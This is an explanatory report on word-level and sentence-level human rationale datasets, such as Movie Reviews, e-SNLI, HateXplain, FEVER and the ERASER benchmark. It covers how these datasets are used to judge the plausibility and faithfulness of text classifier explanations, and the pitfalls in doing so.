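# Word-level and sentence-level human rationale datasets for evaluating explanations of text classifiers

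## What a human rationale is and how it is used to judge an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a person can learn little about why a text received its label by inspecting the network's internal numbers. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain the label, often by picking out the words that supposedly mattered most. They often judge such an explanation by comparing it with a human rationale, the part of the text that a person marked as justifying the label.

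Take this invented film review, which has the label "negative":

> Victor Hale plays a detective who has lost his memory. The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat. I left before the end.

An annotator who marks words might choose the ones in bold:

> Victor Hale plays a detective who has lost his memory. The plot is **dull** and the jokes **fall flat**. I left before the end.

An annotator who marks whole sentences might choose this:

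> Victor Hale plays a detective who has lost his memory. **The plot is dull and the jokes fall flat.** I left before the end.

Both are human rationales for the same label, but they differ in granularity, which is the unit that annotators mark or a model selects. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most scores also count tokens. If each word is one token and punctuation is left out, the review has 24 tokens. The first annotator marked three of them and the second marked nine. A span is an unbroken run of tokens, so the first rationale has two spans ("dull" and "fall flat") and the second has one.

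*Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four granularities: words, snippets of several consecutive words, sentences and paragraphs. It warns against comparing across them. In the film review, for example, an explanation consisting of exactly "dull", "fall" and "flat" matches the first rationale perfectly but recovers only a third of the second. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, found that most creators of datasets with marked text set no restriction on the unit, leaving the choice to annotators.

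Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Herrewijnen and colleagues found "annotator rationale" used for passages that people highlight, comments that people write in their own words, and highlights that a model generates. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight", partly because "rationale" suggests human-like intent when applied to a model. Using "rationale" for the human marking and "explanation" for the model's output avoids most of the confusion.

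### From marking to comparison

People first read the texts and mark the evidence for each label. A model then classifies the same texts, and researchers extract an explanation from it. Some models choose a subset of the text and pass only that subset to the classifier (hard selection). With others, the classifier receives the full text and a separate calculation gives every token an importance score (soft scoring). Researchers can also ask an instruction-following language model for the words that support its answer. Finally, they compare the model's explanation with the evidence people marked, which serves as the reference.

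Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, ran this procedure on four fairly small language models with public weights. One of their test sets contains 263 sentences from English film reviews. About eight people had picked a sentiment for each sentence and then marked the parts that supported their choice. Brandl and Eberle averaged the markings of those who chose correctly and applied a cut-off of one half to get a single rationale. They then asked each model for the sentiment and, if it answered correctly, for the supporting words.

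The models classified these sentences almost perfectly, but the words they relied on matched the words people chose as evidence only moderately. Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How much of this gap is due to the models depends on how well people agree with one another.

The comparison uses only the model's correct answers because a rationale justifies one particular label. If a model calls the Victor Hale review positive, the words that a person marked as evidence for "negative" are no longer a suitable reference. This restriction leaves out the model's mistakes, which are often the cases where someone most wants an explanation.

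### Plausibility and faithfulness

The plausibility of an explanation is how well it agrees with what people consider good evidence for the label, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relied on. The two are easily confused. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that an explanation can have either property without the other, and complain that many researchers do not say which one they are testing.

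Suppose that nearly all the training reviews that mentioned Victor Hale were negative, and that the classifier learned to rely on his name. A second program, trained on human rationales, supplies the explanations. For the review above, it highlights "dull". This explanation is plausible, since an annotator would probably agree with it and it would score well against the first rationale. But it is unfaithful, because the classifier still outputs "negative" when "dull" is replaced with "gripping", and the label changes when the actor's name is replaced.

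If the explanation had highlighted "Victor Hale" instead, it would have been faithful but scored zero against either marking. A low score therefore has at least two possible causes, a bad explanation or an accurate explanation of a bad classifier, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Classifiers learn this kind of shortcut. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the weight it gave each word. "Spielberg" counted as evidence for a positive review, and "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, counted as stronger evidence for a negative review than "failure" did. Nobody can spot such a shortcut by reading the weights of a large neural network, as anyone can with a model this simple, so a plausible explanation could easily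 hide it.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model was correct.

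That objection is stronger against a system designed to persuade its users than against plausibility as a measurement. If another test has already shown that an explanation is faithful, its agreement with people indicates whether the classifier relies on sensible evidence, which a developer would want to know.

Even for plausibility, overlap with an annotator's marking is only a proxy. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes it as a commonly used one and distinguishes it from faithfulness. A reader might find "fall flat" convincing on its own, but it would score zero against an annotator who had marked only "dull". Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), who study hate speech detection in *Disagreeing Rationales*, stress that annotators may highlight different tokens for the same label and that a majority vote discards the difference. Wiegreffe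 and Marasović note that a good explanation can lose points unfairly when a dataset has only one rationale for a text and several would have been reasonable.

### Sufficient and exhaustive markings

Annotators also differ in how much they mark. Suppose an annotator marks only the first "great" in the positive review "A great cast and a great script". This marking is sufficient, because the marked word is enough to justify the label. An exhaustive marking would include all the evidence for the label, so it would also include the second "great". Some papers use "comprehensive" to mean exhaustive, but "exhaustive" is less ambiguous because "comprehensiveness" is also a measure of how much a model's prediction weakens when the rationale is removed.

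An explanation that selects only the second "great" has no overlap with this marking, even though it is the same word used in the same way. An explanation that selects both includes everything the annotator marked, but half of its selection counts as wrong. The Victor Hale review has the same problem, because neither annotator marked "I left before the end", which also suggests a negative opinion.

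Wiegreffe and Marasović use the repeated "great" to make a related point about faithfulness. If the marked occurrence is deleted, a model may still rightly predict "positive" from the other one. They conclude that a rationale can be valid without being exhaustive. But a model designed to select all the evidence cannot be scored fairly against a reference that contains only some of it, so they recommend collecting exhaustive markings to evaluate such models.

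Real markings can fall short in both ways. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example of each. In the first, from a fact-checking dataset, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The marked text leaves out the album's title, so it does not settle the claim on its own. In the second, a Wikipedia comment contains two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. Removing the marked attack left the model's prediction almost unchanged.

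For some labels, no marking can be sufficient. When a comment is labeled as containing no personal attack, the evidence is the absence of an attack, which an annotator cannot highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise checking whether highlighting can explain a label before using markings for it.

Whether annotators mark all the evidence depends largely on their instructions. Herrewijnen and colleagues found very few projects that explicitly asked for all of it. Most asked for something like the most useful sentences, or enough words to support the label.

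### From training classifiers to judging explanations

The practice of asking for enough evidence comes from the original purpose of rationales, which was to train classifiers rather than to judge explanations. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used rationales to try to train better classifiers from less data. A label gives a learning program the right answer for a review but doesn't indicate which words are responsible for it, so a marked phrase adds useful information.

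The researchers deleted a marked phrase from a training review to make a copy with weaker evidence, then trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy, by a set margin. One of the researchers marked an average of about eight and a half phrases in each of 1,800 film reviews. With 1,600 reviews for training, the rationales raised accuracy on unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a separate timing study, most annotators took roughly twice as long to choose a label and mark rationales as to choose a label alone.

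Incomplete markings did little harm when the goal was to train better classifiers. The guidelines read, in part, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Zaidan and colleagues suspected that a lazy annotator would be preferable, because they would quickly mark the most noticeable phrases, which might be the best ones to learn from. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later modeled statistically how annotators choose what to mark, also to train better classifiers.

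Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses of human explanations. The first is as extra training data to improve a classifier, as in the work of Zaidan and colleagues. The second is to train a model to explain its own predictions. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), for example, crowd workers judged that a network trained on human rationales gave explanations that supported its decisions better than those of a network trained without rationales. The third use, and the subject of this report, is to evaluate a model's explanation, with the human rationale as the standard.

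By the late 2010s, research groups were testing their explanation methods on different datasets and with different measures, so nobody could easily tell which method was better. To fix this, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built a shared benchmark, *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), published in 2020. They took seven existing datasets, with tasks ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to the findings of medical trials, and put the texts, labels and human rationales into one format. They also added baseline models and two groups of measures, one for agreement with the human rationales and one for faithfulness. They did not claim to have found the best measures, and declined to rank models by any single one.

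ERASER took its film reviews from Zaidan and colleagues, whose markings were never meant to be complete. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new, exhaustive markings for 200 of the reviews and for parts of two other datasets. For the remaining datasets, they had to judge from how each was made whether its markings were complete. They treated the markings in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as more or less exhaustive, but Carton and colleagues expected the opposite. Wiegreffe and Marasović consider such after-the-fact estimates error-prone and want dataset creators to publish their exact instructions.

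ERASER's measures have stayed in use longer than most of the models tested in the original paper. Muscato and colleagues report that studies of explainable hate speech detection still commonly follow the ERASER framework.

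## Datasets that mark words and phrases

Researchers have collected markings of words and phrases in many kinds of text besides film reviews. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI* from pairs of short sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments, some of which are personal attacks. HateXplain contains social media posts, some of them hateful, and RaFoLa contains news articles that may describe forced labor.

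More recently, Brandl and Eberle added rationales to Climate-Fever, an existing set of climate claims, and *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) covered hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. The table also includes rationales that researchers derived from sentiment ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Most of the table's lengths and shares come from DeYoung and colleagues or Carton and colleagues. Some are based on words and others on tokens, so small differences between rows mean little.

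| Dataset | Texts with markings | Who marked them | Markings per text | Average length | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1,800 film reviews | One of its creators | 1 | 774 tokens | 9% |
| Movie Reviews, exhaustive | 200 test reviews | Hired annotators | 2 (1 released) | 774 tokens | 19% |
| e-SNLI | 569,000 sentence pairs | Crowd workers | 1 in training, 3 in validation and test | 21 words | 25% |
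| CoS-E | 10,962 questions | Crowd workers | 1 | 28 tokens | 27% |
| WikiAttack | About 1,050 comments | Students | Several (1 released) | 52 words | 19% |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | Crowd workers | 3 | – | 19% |
| RaFoLa | 989 news articles | Two annotators | 1 (2 for 100 articles) | 945 tokens | – |
| SST rationales | 9,620 review snippets | Derived from crowd ratings | 1 | 19 words | 35% |
| Climate-Fever rationales | 104 claims, 520 passages | Two students and a researcher | 3 | 200 tokens per claim, with passages | – |
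| X-MuTeST | 16,830 posts and comments | Native speakers | 3 | 6 words (Telugu), 19 (Hindi, English) | 3 to 4 words per hateful text |

### What annotators had to mark

The annotator of Movie Reviews already knew whether each review was positive or negative, and looked for words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. Zaidan and colleagues' guidelines allowed annotators to skim plot summaries. The guidelines' examples of good markings included whole clauses, such as "the romance was enchanting", where "enchanting" might have been enough. As a result, the marked spans are fairly long, at about eight tokens each in the training reviews.

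In e-SNLI the average span is under two tokens. Its creators told crowd workers to concentrate on the less obvious evidence and to ignore words that the two sentences share. They also set a different rule for each label. For a contradiction, workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence. Given the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," a worker might mark "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". For entailment, workers had to mark something in the premise. Marking the hypothesis as well was optional, according to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later account by one of the dataset's creators. For a neutral pair, workers were allowed to mark words only in the hypothesis, a rule that Camburu and colleagues intended to stop them from confusing the two sentences.

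These rules affect how explanations score against e-SNLI. If a model predicts "neutral" and its explanation includes a word from the premise, that word always counts as an error, however sensible it is. A model also needs the word "adult" in both sentences to tell that they may concern the same person, but annotators were told not to mark such repetitions. The markings also reveal some of the labels. A pair with nothing marked in the premise must be neutral, so a classifier trained only on the marked words could learn to recognize neutral pairs without understanding them.

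It is less clear whether e-SNLI's markings are exhaustive. DeYoung et al. and Carton et al. treat them as exhaustive, but the original instructions fully support this only for entailment, where workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise. For neutral and contradiction, Camburu et al. encouraged workers to give all the reasons but required only one.

Workers also had to write a sentence explaining the label, using at least half of the words they had marked. When the researchers checked 1,000 of these sentences, they found an error rate of almost 20% for entailment, partly because workers often gave only one of several reasons. They did not check the markings, but workers who gave only one reason may well have marked only the words for that reason.

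Workers annotating CoS-E saw the question, the possible answers and the correct answer. They marked the words in the question that justified the answer, then wrote a short explanation. The website did not let them continue until they had marked something, even if the question contained little evidence. For example, the correct answer to "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" is "have fun". A worker could mark "with friends", but the question does not state why this suggests fun, because that is common knowledge.

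Rajani and colleagues found that a classifier chose the right answer 53% of the time from the marked words alone, compared with 64% for a similar classifier that read the whole question. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The marked words therefore contain some of the evidence, but they are a weak standard for explaining how anyone gets from the question to the answer.

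WikiAttack's annotators were told to mark every personal attack, so the markings are meant to be exhaustive, though annotators sometimes missed an attack. In RaFoLa, an article can have several labels. These are the 11 indicators of forced labor defined by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, such as excessive overtime and physical or sexual violence. Two annotators looked for each indicator and marked the passages that supported it, so an article can have a separate rationale for each one. An explanation of "excessive overtime" therefore needs to be scored only against the passages marked for overtime. Only 43% of the articles have any indicator.

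The datasets also differ in whether annotators knew the label beforehand. In Movie Reviews, e-SNLI and CoS-E they did, so they were looking for evidence for someone else's conclusion. In HateXplain and RaFoLa, annotators chose the label themselves. They also did so in Yelp-HAT, a dataset of customer reviews that Cansu Sen and colleagues published in 2020, in which crowd workers judged each review's sentiment and marked the words that indicated it. When annotators choose the label, the words they mark are probably closer to the evidence that led them to it. But some of these markings justify the wrong label, and researchers have to discard those or score them separately.

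### How many markings each text has

One person made all the original markings in Movie Reviews. This probably made them more consistent, but someone else might have marked far more or far less. In a smaller study by Zaidan and colleagues, four annotators' individual averages ranged from 5 to 11 phrases per review. A model trained on one person's markings also learns how much that person tended to mark.

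According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, WikiAttack and the exhaustive version of Movie Reviews include only one marking per text, although more than one was collected. Users therefore cannot measure how much the annotators differed or combine the markings in another way. By contrast, HateXplain includes all three markings for each post, and e-SNLI has three for each of its roughly 19,600 validation and test pairs.

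When a dataset provides each person's markings separately, researchers have to decide how to combine them. Suppose three people mark the Victor Hale review. The first marks "dull", the second marks "dull" and "fall flat", and the third marks "plot is dull and the jokes fall flat". A reference that includes every token anyone marked (the union) has eight tokens. Including only tokens that at least two people marked leaves three, and including only those that all three marked (the intersection) leaves one, "dull".

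Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, prepared both a union and an intersection version of HateXplain. The union keeps every word that at least one annotator marked, while the intersection keeps only the words that all of them marked. If annotators marked eight different words between them but all agreed only on "dull", an explanation consisting of "dull" would match the intersection perfectly but recover only an eighth of the union. Two papers that report scores on HateXplain may therefore have used quite different reference rationales.

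### How much of each text is marked

The exhaustive version of Movie Reviews shows how much the original annotator left out. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to re-mark the test reviews, and they spent about five minutes on each review. ERASER also includes exhaustive markings for 50 validation reviews. These markings cover 19% of the text, compared with 7% for the original kind of marking in the other 150 validation reviews. The exhaustive spans are also about twice as long, averaging 13 tokens instead of 7.

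This creates a mismatch between training and testing. In the training reviews, 9% of the text is marked. A model that learns to select that proportion will find only about half of the evidence in a review with 19% marked, even if every token it selects is correct. The low recall would look like a failure of the model, but it would result from the training annotations.

Published figures for the same dataset can also differ. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report that 27% of the text is marked, Carton and colleagues 25%, Kamp and colleagues 21%, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) 18%. Some of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting. For example, DeYoung and colleagues treat the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents, and their figure may leave out sentences with no marked words. Anyone who wants a model to select about as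 much text as people do should measure the marked share on their own copy of the data, with their own tokenizer.

Even a correct average for the share of words marked can hide large differences between labels. Carton and colleagues found that annotators marked almost 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones. In WikiAttack, the share is 35% for personal attacks and under 5% for other comments, where there is usually nothing to mark. A model that always selected 19% of the words, the dataset's average, would select too few in most attacks and far too many in other comments.

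### Rationales derived from other annotation

Some rationales come from annotations made for another purpose. The best-known example is probably the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Richard Socher and colleagues released in 2013. It consists of short snippets from film reviews, each split into a tree of smaller and smaller phrases, down to single words. Crowd workers rated the sentiment of the phrases at every level, but they did not mark the evidence for a snippet's label.

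Carton and colleagues turned these ratings into rationales using a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). They kept a phrase only if its sentiment was stronger than that of every smaller phrase and word inside it. Otherwise, one of those parts could already account for the phrase's sentiment.

Here is the rule applied to part of the Victor Hale review, with invented ratings. The word "flat" is rated −1, and the other single words are neutral.

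| Phrase | Rating | Strongest rating inside it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jokes fall flat | −2 | −2 ("fall flat") | No |
| The jokes | 0 | 0 | No |
| fall flat | −2 | −1 ("flat") | Yes |

The whole sentence is very negative, but no more so than "fall flat", so the rule does not keep all of it. "Fall flat" is more negative than either word alone, so the rule keeps both. An annotator might have chosen the same phrase.

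The rule works less well when the sentiment does not come from particular words. In "I left before the end", every word is neutral on its own. If raters scored the whole sentence −2 and no part of it stronger than −1, the rule would keep all five words. That is reasonable, but the resulting rationale is long and does not show which words matter most.

Carton and colleagues consider these rationales exhaustive because they include every phrase with strong sentiment. Including every such phrase is slightly different from including all the evidence for the label. The rule compares how strong the sentiment is, regardless of whether it is positive or negative, so it would also keep a very negative phrase in a positive snippet. Wiegreffe and Marasović instead describe the method as merging phrases that have the same sentiment as the review, which would leave such a phrase out.

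The size of the rationales is also uncertain. Carton and colleagues report that they cover 35% of the text, while Kamp and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, report 46%. The 263 snippets that people marked directly, which Brandl and Eberle used, are a safer reference for a plausibility test, although there are far fewer of them.

Kamp and colleagues applied the same idea to other kinds of annotation. In the existing AURC-8 dataset, annotators had marked the parts of sentences that make an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The new task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument, and the marked part becomes the rationale, which covers 41% of the text on average. The researchers also used a dataset in which annotators had labeled names. If the task is to decide whether a sentence mentions a person, the person's name is the rationale. Rationales cover only 7%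 of the text across the tasks built from this dataset.

For tasks like these, the reference is hard to dispute because the name itself makes the label correct. They are therefore useful for checking whether an explanation method can find obvious evidence. They are much less useful for judging plausibility in harder tasks, since no annotator had to decide what would convince a reader.

### Newer datasets and other languages

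When Wiegreffe and Marasović surveyed the field in 2021, they knew of only one dataset with explanations that was not entirely in English, and it was for machine translation. In 2022, Jørgensen and colleagues published markings for 250 SST snippets in English and in Danish and Italian translations. For each language, two native speakers with training in linguistics received the correct label and marked the text that supported it. Because the snippets are the same in all three languages, researchers can test whether an explanation method works equally well in each.

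X-MuTeST is much larger, with 6,004 texts in Hindi, 4,492 in Telugu and 6,334 in English, all from existing hate speech datasets. The Hindi and English texts are from Twitter and the Telugu ones are YouTube comments. Three people marked the hateful words in each text. After the first rounds, Rehman and colleagues gave the annotators more guidance and had them mark the texts again, which raised agreement but made the final markings less independent.

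One Hindi comment in the dataset translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark". The annotators marked the Hindi expressions for feeling offended, dogs and barking. All three language models the researchers tried picked out "dogs" but missed the other two, which are very offensive in Hindi. A translated English dataset would probably not reveal this kind of failure, because the insult depends on how Hindi speakers use these expressions.

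The X-MuTeST researchers automatically converted the Telugu comments from Latin script, so the marked words are not exactly what people typed. Annotators marked words only in the hateful texts, which make up 7,924 of the dataset's 16,830. The Telugu comments average six words and a typical rationale has three, so even an explanation made of randomly chosen words would often overlap with the rationale.

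Brandl and Eberle collected a small set of unusually difficult rationales for climate claims. Each claim comes with five Wikipedia passages that another team had retrieved automatically. Annotators read the claim and all the passages, marked words that supported the claim and words that contradicted it, and then decided whether it was true. The researchers first tried to recruit crowd workers, but many struggled with the website and the instructions, so two students and one of the researchers did the work instead.

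Brandl and Eberle averaged the three markings, as with the film reviews, but here a word can pass the cut-off as either supporting or contradicting the claim. A supporting mark counts as 1, a contradicting mark as −1 and no mark as 0. If two people marked a word as supporting and the third left it unmarked, its average is 0.67, which passes the cut-off of 0.5. If the third person marked it as contradicting, the average is 0.33 and the word is dropped. The method thus removes words when people disagree about whether they support or contradict the claim, and such disagreement is likely with these claims. For example, one claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given. Some of the retrieved passages refer to particular years, and one mentions bears without specifying which kind.

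### Short texts and recognizable words

Most texts in these datasets are a sentence or two long. The main exceptions are Movie Reviews, RaFoLa and the climate claims with their passages. In a short text, people have few words to choose from, so a model's explanation is more likely to include the ones they marked.

Many of the labels also depend on words that are easy to recognize. Brandl and Eberle listed the words that people marked most often in three of the datasets. These included "funny", "best" and "bad" in SST, and "hours", "day" and "12" for excessive overtime in RaFoLa. Only one of the top eight words for overtime was also among the eight most common words in the articles overall, excluding words such as "the". A model could find much of this evidence by learning a list of typical words.

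This is less true of RaFoLa's indicator for abuse of vulnerability, which concerns people who are easy to exploit, for example because they do not know the local language. Five of the eight words that people marked most often, such as "workers" and "children", were also among the eight most common words in the articles. For the climate claims, seven of the eight were. Words like "ice" and "warming" appear throughout the passages, whether or not a passage supports the claim. The evidence is what the passage says about the ice, which a few separate words often cannot convey.

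## Datasets that mark sentences and longer passages

Datasets for checking claims or answering questions usually record evidence by the sentence, because a full sentence can state a fact that a few separate words cannot. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) paired short claims with the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute them. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a similar dataset of scientific claims and research paper abstracts. MultiRC (Khashabi and colleagues, 2018) contains questions about short passages. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) used clinical trial reports in which reviewers had recorded sentences about possible bias. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) used whole paragraphs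 from cases at the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR).

The table also includes three datasets that are harder to classify: Evidence Inference (questions about clinical trials), BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles) and BeerAdvocate (beer reviews). The lengths and shares for FEVER, MultiRC, Evidence Inference and BoolQ are for the versions in ERASER.

| Dataset | Size | Who marked the evidence | Unit | Average length | Share marked |
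|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 136,000 claims with evidence | Trained annotators | Sentence | 327 tokens | 20% |
| MultiRC | 5,825 questions | Crowd workers | Sentence | 303 tokens | 17% |
| SciFact | 995 pairs of claim and abstract | Experts and students | One to three sentences | – | – |
| Risk of bias | 2,706 to 11,512 articles per type of bias | Reviewers of medical evidence | Sentence | About 300 sentences | Under one sentence per article |
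| ECtHR | 11,000 cases | The court's own references; a legal expert for 50 cases | Paragraph | – | 24% of paragraphs (training), 31% (test) |
| Evidence Inference | 10,137 questions | Experts | Any span | 4,761 tokens | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | 10,661 questions | Matched automatically; crowd workers for 199 articles | Passage | 3,583 tokens | 7% |
| BeerAdvocate | 994 reviews | – | Sentence | 145 words | – |

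### Claims and the sentences that settle them

FEVER's 50 annotators worked in two stages. First they wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered many of the claims, sometimes making them false. Half the team then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from. If they chose supported or refuted, they also selected the sentences that justified the label, mostly from the opening sections of relevant Wikipedia pages. Under the guidelines, they were to ask whether the selected sentences alone would give them a strong reason to believe the claim was true or false.

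About 17% of the claims require evidence from a combination of sentences, and for 12% the evidence comes from more than one page. For example, one claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Verifying it requires both a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence on another page that identifies that county as the most populous.

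Sentences suited FEVER because a system has to find evidence in Wikipedia and return it with the label, and a sentence is a convenient unit to retrieve. This task did not require annotators to find every relevant sentence. If several entries were equally relevant, such as films in a list, their instructions were to select only the first. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert with no time limit found 34 sentences of evidence. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition based on the dataset, the organizers later checked new evidence that the competing systems had found and used it to extend the test set.

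The version in ERASER is simpler. DeYoung and colleagues removed claims that lacked enough information and claims that had support in more than one document. An explanation therefore only has to pick out the right part of a single text of about 12 sentences, rather than combine evidence from two pages, as it would for the claim about the riots.

In SciFact, Wadden and colleagues define a rationale more strictly, as a minimal set of sentences that an expert could reasonably accept as implying the claim when reading them as premises in the context of the abstract. A premise has to be a statement, so the sentence is a natural unit. Of the dataset's roughly 1,600 rationales, 94% consist of one sentence, and none has more than three. The annotators were three specialists in language processing, five life science undergraduates and five graduate students. They had to mark every rationale they found,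 and about 45% of claim-abstract pairs have two or three. Each rationale is sufficient on its own, so an explanation that contains one complete rationale provides adequate evidence.

A sentence that an expert considers sufficient may still depend on the text around it. For example, one SciFact claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infant development. According to the marked sentence, children in "the intervention group" developed at least as well as those in the control group. This refutes the claim only if the reader knows from elsewhere in the abstract that the intervention was a diet low in saturated fat. A classifier given only this sentence might therefore fail, even though the annotator chose the right evidence.

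Wadden and colleagues used abstracts instead of full articles partly because annotators could annotate more of them, and partly because earlier attempts to annotate full documents had produced low agreement. In both SciFact and FEVER, claims without enough evidence to support or refute them have no rationale, just as the Wikipedia comments without a personal attack have none.

### Sentences recorded for another purpose

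MultiRC's questions are supposed to require information from several sentences. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, its creators collected the sentence markings to check that each question met this requirement. They used sentences as the unit because they were checking how many sentences a reader needed. Other researchers later reused the markings as rationales.

MultiRC's sentences are marked for each question as a whole. Each question has several possible answers, and more than one can be correct. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues turned each answer into a separate example labeled "true" or "false" and gave it the question's rationale. Suppose a question asks which towns a traveler visited, and the marked sentences mention three, including Lyon. A model needs only one of these sentences to accept "Lyon", but all of them to reject "Turin". Both answers have the same reference rationale,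 so an explanation for "Lyon" that contains only the necessary sentence will appear incomplete.

Chalkidis and colleagues also object to treating MultiRC as a true-or-false task with word-level rationales, and consider sentence-level rationales more suitable. The dataset's markings cover full sentences, even if a program scores them token by token.

The risk-of-bias sentences come from the routine work of people who review medical evidence. These reviewers judge whether a trial's design could have distorted its results. The dataset covers four aspects of the design:

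- whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random
- whether the person assigning them could know which group came next
- whether patients and staff knew who received which treatment
- whether the people measuring the results knew

These judgements are somewhat subjective, so reviewers record supporting sentences from the article to make their reasoning more transparent. Zhang and colleagues could therefore use those sentences without annotating the articles again.

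The markings are sparse, however. An article has about 300 sentences but an average of only 0.15 to 0.31 rationales, depending on the aspect, so at least 69% of the articles have a label but no rationale for a given aspect. Researchers can use these articles to train a classifier, but they have no human rationale to compare its explanations with.

Researchers still use this task. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) presents a benchmark that gives a language model a numbered list of sentences from a trial report and a question about bias. The model must return the numbers of the sentences that answer the question, then use those sentences to judge the risk of bias. The numbers let a program match the model's selection to the text exactly, whereas a model asked to quote its evidence might change the wording.

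The ECtHR dataset uses paragraphs as its units because each court judgment sets out the facts of the case in numbered paragraphs, which the judges refer back to when they reach their decision. The task is to predict from the facts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claims a country has violated. For example, a paragraph that describes a beating by police suggests a violation of the ban on torture, while one that gives the applicant's year of birth supports no allegation. Most of these paragraphs make sense alone, and some are only one sentence long, so the distinction between sentences and paragraphs is not always clear.

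Chalkidis and colleagues used a program to find the paragraphs that the judges referred to, and treated those paragraphs as rationales. For 50 test cases, a legal expert also marked all the facts that supported the allegations. In these cases, the expert's rationales cover 36% of the paragraphs and the automatic ones cover 31%. The automatic rationales leave out some relevant facts and include some that the judges mentioned for technical reasons, such as a national court's rejection of the applicant's allegations.

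Despite these differences, Chalkidis and colleagues report that five versions of their model ranked in the same order with either kind of rationale. They suggest that the cheaper automatic rationales may be good enough for ranking systems. The evidence is fairly weak, since the versions differed little compared with the variation between training runs, and two of them swapped places on a second measure.

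### Free markings that are as long as sentences

The word-level and sentence-level categories overlap. In Evidence Inference, which Eric Lehman and colleagues published in 2019, the task is to decide whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change an outcome, such as blood pressure, compared with another treatment. Annotators could mark any span in the article as evidence, and their spans average 39 tokens, slightly longer than the average sentence in these articles. A few words would rarely be enough, because the evidence has to identify both treatments, the outcome and the result.

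As with Movie Reviews, the original markings leave out much of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark all the evidence in 125 articles, which took about half an hour per article. In the validation data, the marked share of the text rose from 1.4% to 4.5%, and the number of spans per question rose from 1.3 to 5. The spans became slightly shorter, so the experts mostly found additional passages that contained the evidence.

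BoolQ's rationales average 110 tokens because that is the length of a typical passage in the dataset. Christopher Clark and colleagues, who published BoolQ in 2019, provided a Wikipedia passage with each question but did not keep the full article. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues automatically searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the text that best matched each passage. They used the match as the rationale and dropped the question if no match was close enough. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much of a passage a person would mark. Crowd workers marked the evidence freely for only 199 test articles, with three people working on each.

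*A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds a class called "snippet" between "word" and "sentence" for such cases. The table shows this class beside the average span length in ERASER's training data. The average sentence length is the number of tokens in each dataset divided by the number of sentences. It is missing for e-SNLI and CoS-E, where the number of sentences depends on arbitrary formatting choices.

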